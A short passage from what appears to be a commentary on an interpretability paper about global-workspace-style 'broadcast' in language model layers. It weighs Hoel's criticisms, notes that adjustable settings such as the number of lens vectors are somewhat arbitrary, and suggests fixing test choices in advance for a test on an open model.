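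His deflationary account of broadcast is harder to dismiss. It holds only that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information, which is close to what the experiments found and doesn't depend on workspace theory. The account is also compatible with the distinction between integrative and output features, because a feature is integrative if later layers use it.

Hoel also complains that the paper is too large for critics to check quickly and may never go through peer review. The paper's many adjustable settings make this a reasonable worry. For example, the number of lens vectors used to split concept vectors differed between experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues call this setting somewhat arbitrary. For its main models, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* fixed the test cases, where to intervene and the measures before evaluation. A test of the J-space on an open model could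 also fix these choices in advance.
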